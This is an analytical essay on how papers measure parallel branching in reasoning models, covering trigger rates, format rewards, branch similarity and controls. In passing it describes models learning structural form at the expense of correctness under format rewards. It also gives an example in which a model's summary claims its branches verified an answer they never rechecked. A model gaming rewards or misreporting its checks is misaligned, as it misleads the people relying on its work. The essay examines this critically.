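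A program that searches for the opening tag reports a trigger rate of 90%. A program that parses the whole block reports 70%, because it requires every tag to open and close in the right order. If it also requires two branches, the rate falls to 60%. If the researcher first excludes the cut-off and malformed responses as invalid, this strictest rule gives six out of eight, or 75%.

Wu and colleagues found that their text-based checker missed rare cases, so in Stage 3 they replaced it with a check based on the structure that the model's attention uses. They don't specify which of the two they used for the trigger rate. Qian and colleagues describe their training rule more explicitly, giving a response the format reward if it contains "at least one correct" parallel block. The average of that reward over a set of responses is the trigger rate under a strict counting rule. A model trained with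 such a reward and then scored on its trigger rate is therefore evaluated on the same measure it was trained to increase. DPT is a mild case, since Qian and colleagues gave the format reward a weight of 0.2, against 1 for a correct answer, and applied it in only two of every ten training steps.

Truncation matters most when the token limit is low. In one analysis by Qian and colleagues, 10.2% of DPT's 1,916 responses reached a limit of 3,000 tokens. About half of the responses were apparently to AIME problems. At worst, if all the truncated responses were to AIME problems and each lost its only block, truncation would have lowered the AIME rates under a strict parser by about 20 points, more than half of their distance from the MATH rate. The real effect is probably much smaller, because many truncated responses will have completed a block before the cutoff. But hard problems do get longer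 responses, so a strict parser and a low limit can together make a model appear to branch less on hard problems even when it doesn't.

If an opening tag is enough for a response to count as parallel, NPR's format has the opposite bias. Its responses start with a block, so even a response that runs out of tokens almost immediately would count. The branches also use up the token limit quickly, because Wu and colleagues changed the engine to count tokens in every branch, not just the longest.

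A last choice is whether to count responses or problems. With eight responses per problem, a researcher could count a problem as parallel if any of the eight branches. A model that branches at random in 62.9% of its responses would then have a rate of

$$1 - (1 - 0.629)^8 \approx 99.96\%.$$

Wu and colleagues divide by the number of "test cases", which could mean problems or responses. The Multiverse figures only make sense as shares of responses. The ambiguity doesn't explain NPR's 100%, because NPR also scored 100% on the benchmarks with one response per problem. Qian and colleagues sampled 16 responses per problem on the AIME, and their rates match whole numbers out of 480, so they also seem to have counted responses. Readers couldn't check this in a paper that reports only round percentages.

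### Eight benchmarks, one main subject

Wu and colleagues conclude from NPR's identical rates on eight datasets that it branches "independent of dataset domain or complexity", but the datasets vary a good deal in complexity and hardly at all in domain. Seven are mathematics sets, and some of these overlap. AMC 2023 comes from the contest that students take to qualify for the AIME, and MATH500 consists largely of older contest problems. The eighth, ZebraLogic, has short answers that a program can check, as do the problems that NPR trained on.

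If one rule makes the model open a block at the start of every such problem, the model will do so on all eight benchmarks, so the eight rates are closer to one observation repeated eight times than to eight tests of generality. NPR's lead over sequential RL on all eight needs the same caution. The results come from a single pair of training runs, and a run that happened to turn out better at contest mathematics would lead on most of the benchmarks at once. If the two models were equally good, the probability of NPR winning all eight would be 1 in 256 only if the benchmarks were independent.

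BIGAI describes the gains more cautiously than the paper does, warning that they may not carry over to open-ended tasks. Trigger rates on such tasks would help show whether the model uses the same layout for everything. Blocks in a reply to a request for a synonym or a one-sentence translation would suggest that it does, while their absence would show that it at least responds differently to different kinds of task. Qian and colleagues also tested DPT on coding and on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, where it was more accurate than the models they compared it with, but they report trigger rates only for the mathematics benchmarks.

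### What a paper needs to report

For readers to interpret a trigger rate, a paper should report:

1. the full prompt in training and in testing, including any instruction about format;
2. the format rewards and filters, with the trigger rate before and after each stage of training;
3. the tags that the software writes itself, and what it does with invalid responses;
4. the rule for counting a response as parallel, including the minimum number of branches and the treatment of unclosed blocks;
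5. the token limit, the share of responses that reached it, and the number of responses per problem, with raw counts;
6. separate rates for different kinds of task, including some on which branching has no obvious use.

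## Training experiments that raise or lower the count

A single finished model gives only one trigger rate, so researchers learn more by training the same model in several ways that raise or lower the rate and checking how accuracy changes. Training that removes branching should lower accuracy somewhat if branching helps the model solve problems. If branching is only a layout, a reward should be able to raise the rate with little gain in accuracy.

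### High rates and low scores

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-R1*, ran the fullest experiment of this kind. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pre-trained, and first gave it SFT on branching solutions that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote for about 7,000 grade-school problems from GSM8K. They had to use easy problems because the 8-billion-parameter model produced the required layout for 83.7% of the GSM8K problems but for none of 17,916 harder ones.

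The next stage was RL on the same easy problems. A response scored +1 if it contained a parallel block and reached the right answer, and −1 otherwise, so even a correct sequential solution scored −1. The last stage used RL on the harder problems and rewarded only accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues also built a version whose branches can't attend to each other. They skipped the RL on easy problems for this version and tried three rewards for the RL on harder ones. Accuracy in the table is the mean over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH.

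| Training | Branches isolated | Trigger rate (%) | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | no | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| SFT only | yes | 95.6 | 31.7 |
| Plain RL, no branching | – | 0.0 | 45.1 |
| Full recipe | no | 27.3 | 48.9 |
| SFT, then RL for accuracy | yes | 13.6 | 47.1 |
| SFT, then RL with alternating rewards | yes | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| SFT, then RL for branching | yes | 80.3 | 43.5 |

The models that branch most often score lowest. After SFT, the model branches in almost every response but scores 9 points below a model that never branches. The best model branches in about a quarter of its responses.

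The 3.8-point lead of that best model over plain RL is the main evidence that branching helps. (The abstract's "8.4%" is the same lead as a proportion of 45.1.) But the two models also differ in their training data and prompts. The plain-RL model never trained on the 8-billion-parameter model's worked solutions. Zheng and colleagues gave it extra RL on the GSM8K problems, which brought it to 45.3, but that supplies the questions without the solutions. A fairer baseline would get SFT on ordinary sequential solutions generated by the same 8-billion-parameter model, and then the same RL. The baseline's prompt has only an instruction to think step by step, while the branching model's has detailed instructions, and removing them lowered the branching model's score by 1.8 points.

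The lead also nearly disappeared when Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment, training their own Parallel-R1 and plain-RL baseline from the same base model. On the same four benchmarks, with a smaller MATH set, the version without isolated branches averaged 44.8 and plain RL 44.6, so the lead shrank from 3.8 points to 0.2. The version with isolated branches did slightly better, at 45.4. The repeat used batches half the size, among other differences, but a benefit that shrinks this much is not secure.

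### What the rewards moved

The three runs with isolated branches make a cleaner comparison because they share a starting point and differ in the reward. One run rewarded accuracy alone, and another rewarded branching directly. Zheng and colleagues don't give the formula for the branching reward, but accuracy rose by almost 12 points over the SFT model, so the reward presumably gave some credit for correct answers too. The alternating run rewarded accuracy alone for eight of every ten steps. In the other two, a correct answer with a block earned 1.2, a correct answer without one earned 1.0, and anything else earned −1.

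That small bonus raised the trigger rate from 13.6% to 63.0%, while mean accuracy went from 47.1 to 46.8. So a reward can add blocks to about half of a model's responses with almost no effect on its average score. The stronger reward raised the rate to 80.3% and lowered mean accuracy by 3.6 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to produce the structural form at the expense of correctness. But nearly three quarters of the loss comes from AMC 2023, a benchmark with only 40 problems, where accuracy fell from 69.7% to 59.4%. The AIME 2025 score didn't change. Because each reward was tested in only one run, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

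The fall from 95.6% to 13.6% under the accuracy reward probably means that blocks made correct answers less likely on most of the training problems. The RL method, GRPO, scores each response relative to others for the same problem, as NPR's method does. When only some of those responses branched, blocks lost probability if the branching responses scored worse. Because the comparison is within a problem, the problem's difficulty can't explain the fall. But GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so blocks would also have become rarer if they merely tended to appear in rambling or unfinished responses.

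It is tempting to read the surviving 13.6% as the cases where branching pays. Suppose that branching responses account for the whole advantage over plain RL. If $r$ is the trigger rate and $g$ the average gain in accuracy on the responses that branch, the overall advantage is

$$\Delta = r\,g.$$

For the accuracy-only run, $\Delta = 2.0$ and $r = 0.136$, so $g$ is nearly 15 points. For the alternating run, $\Delta = 1.7$ and $r = 0.63$, so $g$ is under 3 points. A selective model could produce this pattern by keeping the few valuable blocks and dropping the rest. The pattern could also appear if the blocks do nothing and the worked solutions or the prompt gave both runs about 2 extra points on every kind of response. I think the second explanation is at least as likely, since it doesn't require a few blocks to have a large effect.

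The RL stage that rewarded the block layout on easy problems had opposite effects on the two versions of the model. In the version without isolation, leaving the stage out lowered the final score from 48.9 to 46.6. In the version with isolation, adding it lowered the score from 47.1 to 38.5. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the isolated model overfitted to superficial patterns on the easy problems.

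### Branching as a scaffold

Branching could also be useful during training but unnecessary afterwards. To test this, Zheng and colleagues trained the isolated version with the alternating reward for 200 steps, then rewarded only accuracy. The trigger rate fell after the switch, but accuracy on AIME 2025 kept improving and peaked at 25.6%. They call branching a scaffold because, in their view, early forced exploration led the model to better ways of solving problems, which it kept after it had mostly stopped using blocks.

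If they are right, the trigger rate is a poor measure of what a model has learned from branching, because the benefit remains after the model stops using the format. The model might still compare two approaches in ordinary prose, without tags that a program could count.

The evidence for this is a peak score on 30 problems. With 16 responses per problem, sampling error gives each measurement a standard deviation of up to about 2 points, so the best of 20 equally good checkpoints would score as much as 3.5 points too high. Zheng and colleagues describe the result as a 42.9% improvement over the baseline, which implies a baseline of 17.9%, but plain RL scores 14.8% in their main results. The higher figure may be the baseline's own peak, in which case the same bias inflates both scores. The choice of checkpoint can't explain a gap of almost 8 points, but a single pair of runs can't show how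 much results vary between runs with the same setup.

The most useful control would start from the same SFT checkpoint, train for the same number of steps, and reward accuracy throughout. The accuracy-only run in the table above is close to this and reached 17.7% on AIME 2025, but it had only 300 steps of RL and might have kept improving. A second control should reward a pointless layout, such as a heading before every calculation, for the first 200 steps and then drop that reward. If this model also reached 25%, the gain would have come from the change of reward or the longer training, not from exploration. Each control needs several runs, compared at a step chosen in advance.

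### Blocks that move towards the end

Zheng and colleagues also measured where the blocks appeared by dividing the position of each block's first token by the length of the response. The average rose steadily during RL. They think a weak model branches early to find a solution, while a stronger one solves the problem in a single chain and then branches to verify the answer. They see the later branching as caution, because an early block could derail a solution that was going well.

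The average starting position could rise without any block changing its purpose. If half the blocks start 20% of the way through a response and half start 80% of the way through, eliminating the early ones raises the average from 50% to 80%, although no block has moved. This could have happened here because training with the accuracy reward was removing most of the blocks. A block that comes after the answer can hardly lower accuracy, so this training would also put little pressure on the model to drop it.

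Their own example of late verification is not very convincing. The problem is to find the sum of all bases $b > 9$ in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The model gets the correct answer, 70, and then opens a block with two branches. In one, it writes that the digits 9 and 7 require a base above 7, which is wrong because the digit 9 requires a base above 9. In the other, it restates the divisibility condition and writes that the earlier calculation was simpler. It recalculates nothing in either branch, but writes in the summary that the block has confirmed the solutions.

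A single example can't show what most late blocks do. A better test would compare the answer before each block with the answer after it. Real verification should sometimes change the answer, and more often from wrong to right than the reverse.

### A falling rate and a rising score

Qian and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained DPT, their method that rewards branches for beginning differently. The trigger rate fell from nearly 100% after SFT to about 65% during RL, while accuracy kept rising. They describe this as the model learning to branch selectively.

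The final rate may reflect the reward more than the model's judgement. Zheng and colleagues' alternating run used a bonus with the same size and schedule as DPT's format reward, and its rate ended at 63.0%. Without such a bonus, their rate dropped to 13.6%. This suggests that accuracy training was pushing the rate down and the bonus was holding it up. If Qian and colleagues had doubled the bonus, the model would probably have looked less selective, even if branching had been just as useful on each problem.

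Qian and colleagues also trained variants of DPT that compared the first one to four tokens of the branches, with either an all-or-nothing score or a graded one. They report eight runs, including one without any diversity reward. On AIME 2025, the trigger rates range from 38.1% to 75.0% and the accuracies from 17.1% to 20.8%, with a correlation of about −0.07. The run that branched most scored 17.9%, while the two most accurate runs branched in 51.9% and 52.9% of their responses. Qian and colleagues conclude that how often a model branches matters less than how well it explores.

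The rates in these runs don't consistently rise or fall with the length of the comparison either. With the all-or-nothing score, they are 60.4% for one token, 75.0% for two, 48.8% for three and 51.9% for four. Much of that spread may be chance variation between training runs. If so, two models' trigger rates can differ by 20 points because of chance in training, even when each rate has a small margin of error.

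A rising score also doesn't show that every part of the decline was an improvement. *AdaptR1* (2026) describes a method for teaching models to skip written thinking. Up to step 80 of training, the model appeared to be cutting only unnecessary thinking. On questions that require several facts, thinking fell from about 120 tokens to 80 while the score rose from 0.4 to above 0.6. Thinking then fell further, to about 60 tokens, and the score dropped to 0.45.

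### Well-formed output and right answers

The models so far began with no reasoning training, but Qwen3-8B, which Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used in *ThreadWeaver*, already wrote long chains of reasoning and solved 76.0% of AIME 2024 problems. They trained it on 959 solutions that GPT-5 had rewritten into branches, then on 17,491 branching solutions that the model had produced itself, and then with RL. The RL reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus a bonus of up to 0.2 for shortening the longest path through the response. Wrong answers earned no bonus.

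At each stage they measured how many responses were well formed, meaning that every block the model opened was also properly closed. The well-formed share and the accuracy move separately:

| Model | Well-formed (%) | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untouched | – | 76.0 |
| After SFT on 959 solutions | 56.4 | 74.5 |
| The same, after RL | 41.9 | 77.9 |
| After SFT on 17,491 more solutions | 77.0 | 74.0 |
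| The same, after RL | 72.4 | 79.9 |

The larger SFT set raised the well-formed share by more than 20 points, but accuracy stayed about the same. RL then improved accuracy from both starting points while making the format worse. Lian and colleagues explain that many format errors come from responses that ran out of tokens or stopped without closing a block, and that the grader checks only the final boxed answer. A model can therefore break the format without lowering its score. The best model overall came from the better-formatted SFT checkpoint, but that checkpoint had also trained on many more correct solutions, so the better format may not be why the model did best.

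The well-formed share differs from the trigger rate, which is 85.2% for the final model on AIME 2024. If both figures describe the same responses, and responses without any blocks pass the format check, then the 27.6% that fail it must all have opened a block. The strict counting rule, which requires every block in a response to be intact, would then give only about 58% for the same model, compared with 85.2% under the loose rule.

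Lian and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with sequential RL under the same settings. This model averaged 72.2% over six benchmarks, and ThreadWeaver averaged 71.9%. Branching made no real difference to accuracy, but it shortened the longest path from an average of 15,100 tokens to 13,200, which is a success for a system designed to save time. A trigger rate of 85% can therefore reflect training for speed rather than a better way of finding answers.

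The same caution applies to newer reward functions that favor more branching. In *Parason*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that imitation doesn't teach a model when parallelism is worth using, so they add RL. But their reward depends partly on the share of tokens inside branches, along with accuracy and latency.

### NPR against its controls

NPR branches in every response, so it has to be compared with models that Wu and colleagues trained without branching. Their two SFT models scored almost the same over eight benchmarks, averaging 59.0% when trained on branching solutions and 58.2% when trained on sequential ones. Each model scored higher on four benchmarks, although Wu and colleagues call the improvements from branching consistent, with only minor regressions. The branching model is 5.8 points ahead on AIME 2025 and 5.7 points behind on AMC 2023.

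Branching did worse in Lian and colleagues' version of this comparison. They fine-tuned two base models on about 1,000 solutions, either sequential or branching. On AIME 2024, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 37.4% with sequential solutions and 32.4% with branching ones. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.1% and 45.5%, respectively. Lian and colleagues describe the gap as roughly 5 points for both sizes, though it is almost 10 for the larger model. Part of the gap may come from GPT-5 having rewritten the branching solutions but not the sequential ones.

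The source of the training solutions seems to matter more than their layout. When Wu and colleagues trained NPR's starting model on the Multiverse examples, which derive from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it averaged 50.1%, against 59.0% when trained on branching solutions from a model of its own kind. Lian and colleagues found a 12-point gap on AIME 2024 between training on the Multiverse examples and training on their own. In each comparison, both sets of examples teach branching, so a team that compared one of these models with a sequential baseline could conclude that branching is harmful or harmless depending on which examples it used.

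NPR's 3-point lead over sequential RL favours branching more clearly, but the sequential run's starting checkpoint is uncertain. Wu and colleagues' results table appears to list the branching SFT checkpoint, as the previous section assumed, but they describe the model in the text as trained purely sequentially. If it started from the sequential SFT model instead, it gained 3.8 points from RL, compared with NPR's 6.0, which reduces branching's advantage from 3 points to 2.2.

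The untouched instruction-tuned model is the hardest control to beat. NPR scores 1.3 points higher on average but slightly lower on HMMT and OlympiadBench, and no single benchmark shows a difference larger than its margin of error. Wu and colleagues took three of the untouched model's eight scores from earlier publications, so some of the differences may come from how the tests were run.

If NPR had learned to search more widely, it should solve more problems at least once in several attempts. Wu and colleagues measured this with eight responses per problem. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one correct response fell from 86.7% for the untouched model to 80.0% for NPR, a difference of two problems out of 30, even though average accuracy rose from 60.0% to 63.3%. NPR gained two problems each on AIME 2025 and HMMT, so coverage did not fall consistently, but Wu and colleagues'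 claim that it "reliably increases" is too strong.

Qian and colleagues extended the same idea to as many as 256 responses per problem on AIME 2025. With one response, their Parallel-R1 scored 18.3%, compared with 16.0% for plain RL, but with 256 it scored 50.9%, compared with 56.0%. This counts against the view that branching teaches exploration. Further responses may add less when each one already contains several attempts, but that would explain only why the branching model's lead shrinks, not why it ends up behind.

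The weaker starting model gained more, 24.5 points, but that only brought it to 64.4%, within a point of the instruction-tuned model's score before further training. The instruction-tuned model is a version of the same Qwen3-4B that had already been through RL, and it reached that score without any branching. The larger gain may therefore come mostly from additional training rather than from branching. The paper has no sequential run from the weaker model to test this, which is the most important gap in its controls.

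### Two numbers and what they leave open

A rate and an accuracy that move independently are good evidence that the rate doesn't measure how much branching helps. They are much weaker evidence that branching doesn't help at all. If $A_b$ is a model's accuracy when it branches and $A_s$ its accuracy when it doesn't, its overall accuracy is

$$A = r A_b + (1 - r) A_s,$$

and very different models can share the same $r$ and $A$.

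Two hypothetical models each branch on half of their problems and solve 50% overall. The first branches on problems it would otherwise struggle with. It solves 60% of those but would solve 20% without branching, and it solves 40% of the rest. The second branches at random and solves 50% whether or not it branches.

Reporting $A_b$ and $A_s$ separately would distinguish these two models. It would not distinguish the first from a third model that gains nothing from blocks but uses them on easier problems, 60% of which it solves with or without them. To tell all three apart, an experimenter also has to stop the models from branching and give them the same problems again. The first would then drop from 50% to 30%, and the other two would stay at 50%.

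## What the branches contain

Two branches can contain two different ways of solving a problem or the same way written twice. The trigger rate is identical in both cases, and the final score may be too, so someone has to read the branches to tell which case it is.

### How alike the branches are

Qian and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare the branches in 1,156 parallel blocks that each had two complete branches. The blocks came from their own copy of Parallel-R1 at step 200 of its RL training. GPT-5-mini rated how similar each pair was in approach, structure, mathematical technique, style of expression and overall strategy, and gave 61.81% of the pairs a score of 0.9 or higher. In the example they print, both branches rely on the same observation about how vertices line up and conclude that a probability is 1/8. They call this similarity mode collapse, meaning that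 a model keeps producing one kind of output where several are possible.

The percentage is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Qian and colleagues call it a "judge-based indication of overlap" that depends on how the evaluation was set up. People reviewed all the judge's explanations, but the paper doesn't report how often the judge agreed with human ratings or explain how five comparisons were combined into one score. One of the five compares style, so the score doesn't measure method alone. The percentage also doesn't match a whole number of pairs, since 714 out of 1,156 would be 61.76% and 715 would be 61.85%.

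A bigger problem is that "collapse" implies the branches used to be more varied, but the team judged only one checkpoint. Before RL, the model had learned to branch from solutions to grade-school problems, many of which have only one sensible method, so its branches may have been just as similar then. Running the same judge on the SFT checkpoint would show whether RL made any difference. It would also help to score some control pairs, such as a solution and a paraphrase of it, or two textbook solutions that use different methods. Without these controls, a score of 0.9 is hard to interpret, because any two solutions to the same problem share its numbers and notation.

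Similar concerns apply to complete solutions sampled separately. *DeepPrune* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 solutions per problem from four reasoning models and compared all 120 possible pairs. On average, more than 80% of pairs had the same final answer, and for GLM-4.5-Air the share was 94.5%. The paper treats this as redundancy, but correct answers always agree, so a model that solves each problem 90% of the time will produce matching answers in at least 81% of pairs, even if it never uses the same method twice. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) interrupted sampled solutions at intervals to ask for an answer, and found that the eventual majority answer first took the lead, on average, 31% of the way through the longest solution. That makes much of the later text unnecessary for the vote, but it doesn't show that the solutions share a method.

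### Why rewarding answers could make branches alike

Qian and colleagues trace the similarity to the reward. When RL scores only the final answer, training maximizes

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r\big(\hat{y}(\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_K),\, y^*\big)\right],$$

where $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_K$ are the branches, $\hat{y}$ is the answer the model draws from them, and $y^*$ is the correct answer. Nothing in the formula rewards differences between branches. One model writes them all, so if one line of reasoning is the most reliable, training reinforces it in every branch until they all follow it.

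Their introduction describes this as something that RL "inherently" does. In an appendix they are more careful, and write that the argument doesn't establish "inevitable collapse". The appendix is right, because different branches can earn more reward if the model uses them well. Suppose method A solves 60% of problems and method B solves 50%, independently of each other, and repeating a method gives the same result. Two branches that both use A score 60%. With one branch for each method, the score depends on the summary:

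- If it recognizes a correct answer whenever there is one, the model scores $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$.
- If it always copies the branch that used A, the model scores 60%.
- If it picks a branch at random, the model scores 55%.

The same reward therefore favours branches that differ from each other when the summary is good, and identical branches when it is poor. If answer-only RL does make branches more alike, one possible reason is that the model can't distinguish correct branches from incorrect ones.

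The layout may also contribute. In the version of Parallel-R1 with isolated branches, both branches start from the same text and the same opening tag, and no plan assigns them different methods, so they are two samples from the same distribution. The model can make its choice of method more random, but it can't assign method A to one branch and method B to the other. Multiverse and NPR avoid this by writing an outline for each branch before the branches start.

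*Outline-Guided Path Exploration*, or *OPE* (2026), has a different explanation, which concerns separately sampled solutions. It splits the information that $N$ solutions carry about the answer $Y$ to a question $Q$ into what each one adds to those before it:

$$I(P_1, \ldots, P_N; Y \mid Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} I(P_i; Y \mid P_{1:i-1}, Q).$$

If the solutions repeat each other, the later terms approach zero. On hard problems, many solutions may converge on a few wrong answers and outnumber a correct one. In this account, post-training in general causes the repetition by narrowing what a model writes, whether or not the model learned to branch. If so, similar branches would be one symptom of a wider loss of variety.

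Isolated branches that repeat a method can still check each other's arithmetic, but not the method itself.

### Rewarding a different first word

DPT, the remedy that Qian and colleagues propose, adds a diversity term to the reward:

$$R = r_{\text{correct}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{diversity}}.$$

In the main version, with two branches, the diversity term is 1 if their first content tokens differ and 0 if they match. The team compared the openings because each token influences the ones after it, so a different start may lead to a different solution. They rejected comparing whole branches word by word because length and phrasing distort the result, and they rejected a judge model because it is expensive and the trained model might learn to exploit it.

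They acknowledge that it may not. A branch that starts "Count the multiples of 3" and one that starts "We count the multiples of 3" would earn full credit. For isolated branches, the expected diversity reward is

$$1 - \sum_w p_w^2,$$

where $p_w$ is the probability that a branch opens with token $w$. Two equally likely openings give 0.5 and ten give 0.9, even if all ten introduce the same method. Tu and colleagues found that much longer openings are also a poor guide to what follows. They used a standard text-similarity model on the first 700 tokens of two solutions to predict whether the final answers would match. It achieved an AUROC of 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

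DPT's branches did become more different on the surface. Qian and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the share of the two branches' combined vocabulary that appears in both. Averaged over the four mathematics benchmarks, the distance rose from 0.55 for Parallel-R1 to 0.91 for DPT. If both branches have equally large vocabularies, they went from sharing about 62% of their words to sharing about 17%, which is surprisingly little for two attempts at the same problem. But unequal lengths could produce the same figure, and the paper doesn't report branch lengths. For example, the distance is also 0.91 if one branch has only 10 distinct words and the other has those 10 plus 100 more. GPT-5-mini rated DPT's branches as more varied on all five of its points, which is better evidence than the word counts, though the uncertainties noted earlier still apply.

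Accuracy improved much less. The published average rose from 49.3 to 51.3, but it combines four scores for single responses with three that count a problem as solved if any of 16 responses is correct.

| | Parallel-R1 | DPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the single-response scores | 45.4 | 46.4 | 1.0 |
| Mean of the 16-response scores | 54.6 | 57.8 | 3.2 |
| Published average of all seven | 49.3 | 51.3 | 1.9 |

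Nearly half of the gain in the published average comes from the 16-response score on AIME 2024, which rose from 37.1 to 43.3, or about two problems out of 30. In a comparison of branch numbers, the paper gives that DPT score as 40.2. The 40.2 is probably a copying error, because it is also DPT's score on AIME 2025, and 43.3 appears in two tables. If 40.2 were correct, the average would be 50.8, and two of the versions that compare four tokens would score higher than the main one.

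All seven versions with a diversity reward have a higher average than the run without one, by between 0.2 and 1.9 points. But they all share that one baseline run. If the reward had no effect, the baseline would still come last among eight equally good runs one time in eight. The team also chose the main version for its results on these same benchmarks, so its lead is probably somewhat inflated. A reward for the Jaccard distance itself did worse than no diversity reward, with an average of 47.8. (Three of its seven scores are identical to those of another model in the table, so there may be a copying error here too.)

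DPT's single-response accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested, by between 0.6 and 2.5 points, when it used four branches instead of two. If each branch explored a new approach, four should do better than two. The 16-response score rose by 1.0 point on AIME 2025 and 0.5 on AMC 2023, but it fell on AIME 2024 by 2 or 5 points, depending on which of the two published figures is right.

The best sign that diversity helped exploration comes from sampling 256 responses per problem on AIME 2025. DPT solved 57.0% of the problems at least once, one percentage point more than plain RL, whereas Parallel-R1 had solved fewer than plain RL. The diversity reward seems to have removed a disadvantage of branching but given it little advantage over plain RL.

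In their own case study, two branches open differently but make the same deduction. The question is how many complex numbers satisfy $z^5 = \bar{z}$. With $z = re^{i\theta}$, the equation splits into $r^5 = r$ for the size of $z$ and a condition on its angle. DPT opens a block for the size. One branch factors $r^5 = r$ and finds that $r$ is 0 or 1. The other starts with the label of a geometric interpretation, then derives the same result from the same equation and mentions the unit circle. After the block, the model solves the angle condition in ordinary text, finds six solutions, and adds $z = 0$ to get the correct total of seven.

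Parallel-R1 gets eight because it makes an algebra mistake in the angle condition before opening its block. Both branches repeat the mistake, and the summary confirms it. Qian and colleagues present the two responses as a contrast between diverse and redundant branches, but in both responses the part that determined the answer was outside the block.

### One triangle, three plans

The NPR paper includes a geometry solution in which the branches look more varied than they are. Wu and colleagues present it as an example of "exploring different methods to independently solve problems". In triangle $ABC$, the altitudes $AD$ and $BE$ meet at the orthocentre $H$, and the model has to find the angle $AHB$. The angles at $A$ and $B$ are 54° and 52°, so the angle at $C$ is 180° − 54° − 52° = 74°.

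| Plan | How the branch reaches its answer |
|---|---|
| Use the relationship between the altitudes and the angles of the triangle | 180° − 74° = 106° |
| Chase angles in the cyclic quadrilateral $ADHE$ | Gets 142° for an intermediate angle, drops the approach, then 180° − 74° = 106° |
| Use the known result that $AHB = 180° - C$ | 180° − 74° = 106° |

The answer is correct, but all three branches end with the same subtraction. Only the quadrilateral plan describes a different method, and it can't work as written because $H$ lies on the altitude $AD$, so $A$, $H$ and $D$ are collinear and $ADHE$ isn't a proper quadrilateral. The branch also gives an intermediate angle as 142° when it should be 128°. It then switches to "a better approach" and reaches the same formula as the other two branches. The summary still lists cyclic quadrilateral angle chasing among the strategies that confirm the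 result.

A second block tries to verify the answer, again with $ADHE$. It then switches to $BDHE$, which fails for the same reason, since $B$, $H$ and $E$ are also on one line. It finally accepts the answer on the grounds that the other approaches don't contradict it, so the check relies on the result it was supposed to test.

This response counts as a success under a trigger count. It has two blocks, one with three branches and one with two, so it passes even a rule that requires at least two branches. A content check would find one working method in the first block and a failed verification in the second. It would also show that a different method was available. In triangle $AHB$, the angle at $A$ is 90° − 52° = 38° and the angle at $B$ is 90° − 54° = 36°, which leaves 106° for the angle at $H$ without using the angle at $C$.

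The distinction matters when a model uses the wrong formula. The corresponding angle at the point where the angle bisectors meet is $90° + C/2$, which here would be 127°. If the model had used this formula by mistake, all three branches could have given 127°, while the calculation in triangle $AHB$ would have exposed the error. Wu and colleagues note that NPR's errors typically come from a wrong high-level plan that spreads through many branches.

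In their other published example, the branches disagree, and the summary has real work to do. The model has to find where the function

$$f(x) = \frac{2-x}{\log(2-\log(x-2))}$$

is defined. Two branches correctly exclude $x = 12$, which makes the denominator zero. The third claims that this adds no restriction because an earlier condition, $x < 10$, already rules it out, but no such condition exists. The summary reworks the limits and gives the right answer, all values between 2 and 102 except 12. Because the summary recalculates so much, it isn't clear how far it depended on the branches.

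Two examples chosen by the developers can't show how often either pattern occurs. To estimate that, readers would have to count the distinct methods in each block of a random sample, ideally without knowing which model wrote the block or whether its answer was right.

### Branching without tags

A trigger count can also miss exploration that has no tags. Yang and colleagues found parallel structure almost everywhere in sequential traces, but those traces would all have a trigger rate of zero.

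Zhang and colleagues' paper on Parason includes a trace of this kind, in which DeepSeek-R1 has to make 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10. It tries $(9+9) \times (10-6)$ and gets 72, then $(9+9-10) \times 6$ and gets 48. After several more failures it finds $9 \times 10 \div 6 + 9 = 24$. The trace has no branch tags, yet it contains more ideas than NPR's five tagged branches on the triangle. The attempts aren't necessarily independent, since the model can use the fact that 72 was too big when it chooses the next one. But they are real alternatives, and the model drops the ones that fail.

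Like Yang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues separate subtasks, all of which are needed for the answer, from trials, which are competing attempts that may fail. Zhang's team labelled the reasoning of nine models on the first 100 problems of two datasets, OpenMathReasoning (mathematics problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions).

| Model | Trials, OpenMathReasoning (%) | Trials, Humanity's Last Exam (%) |
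|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.6 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.1 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 52.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.3 | 61.2 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 57.0 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.6 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 50.6 |

On the harder dataset, most branches are trials for every model, and the share of trials is higher than on OpenMathReasoning in all nine cases. This fits the idea that models try more alternatives when they are less sure how to proceed, although the datasets also differ in subject.

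The exact shares depend heavily on the labelling. The labelling prompt offers only two options, subtask and trial, so a step that simply continues the previous one must still get one of those labels. For open models, the team first used another prompt to divide the trace into steps, with "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" as likely signs of a new step. A model that often writes "Wait" may therefore appear to take more separate steps than it does. For the commercial models, the team had only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out failed attempts.

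Yang and colleagues had found the opposite balance, with alternatives making up only about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's parallel structures and a tenth of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's. They used different questions, and counted groups of steps that could run in parallel instead of labelling every step. Neither paper reports a comparison with human labels, so the share of exploration in these traces is still uncertain, though even the lower estimate is well above zero.

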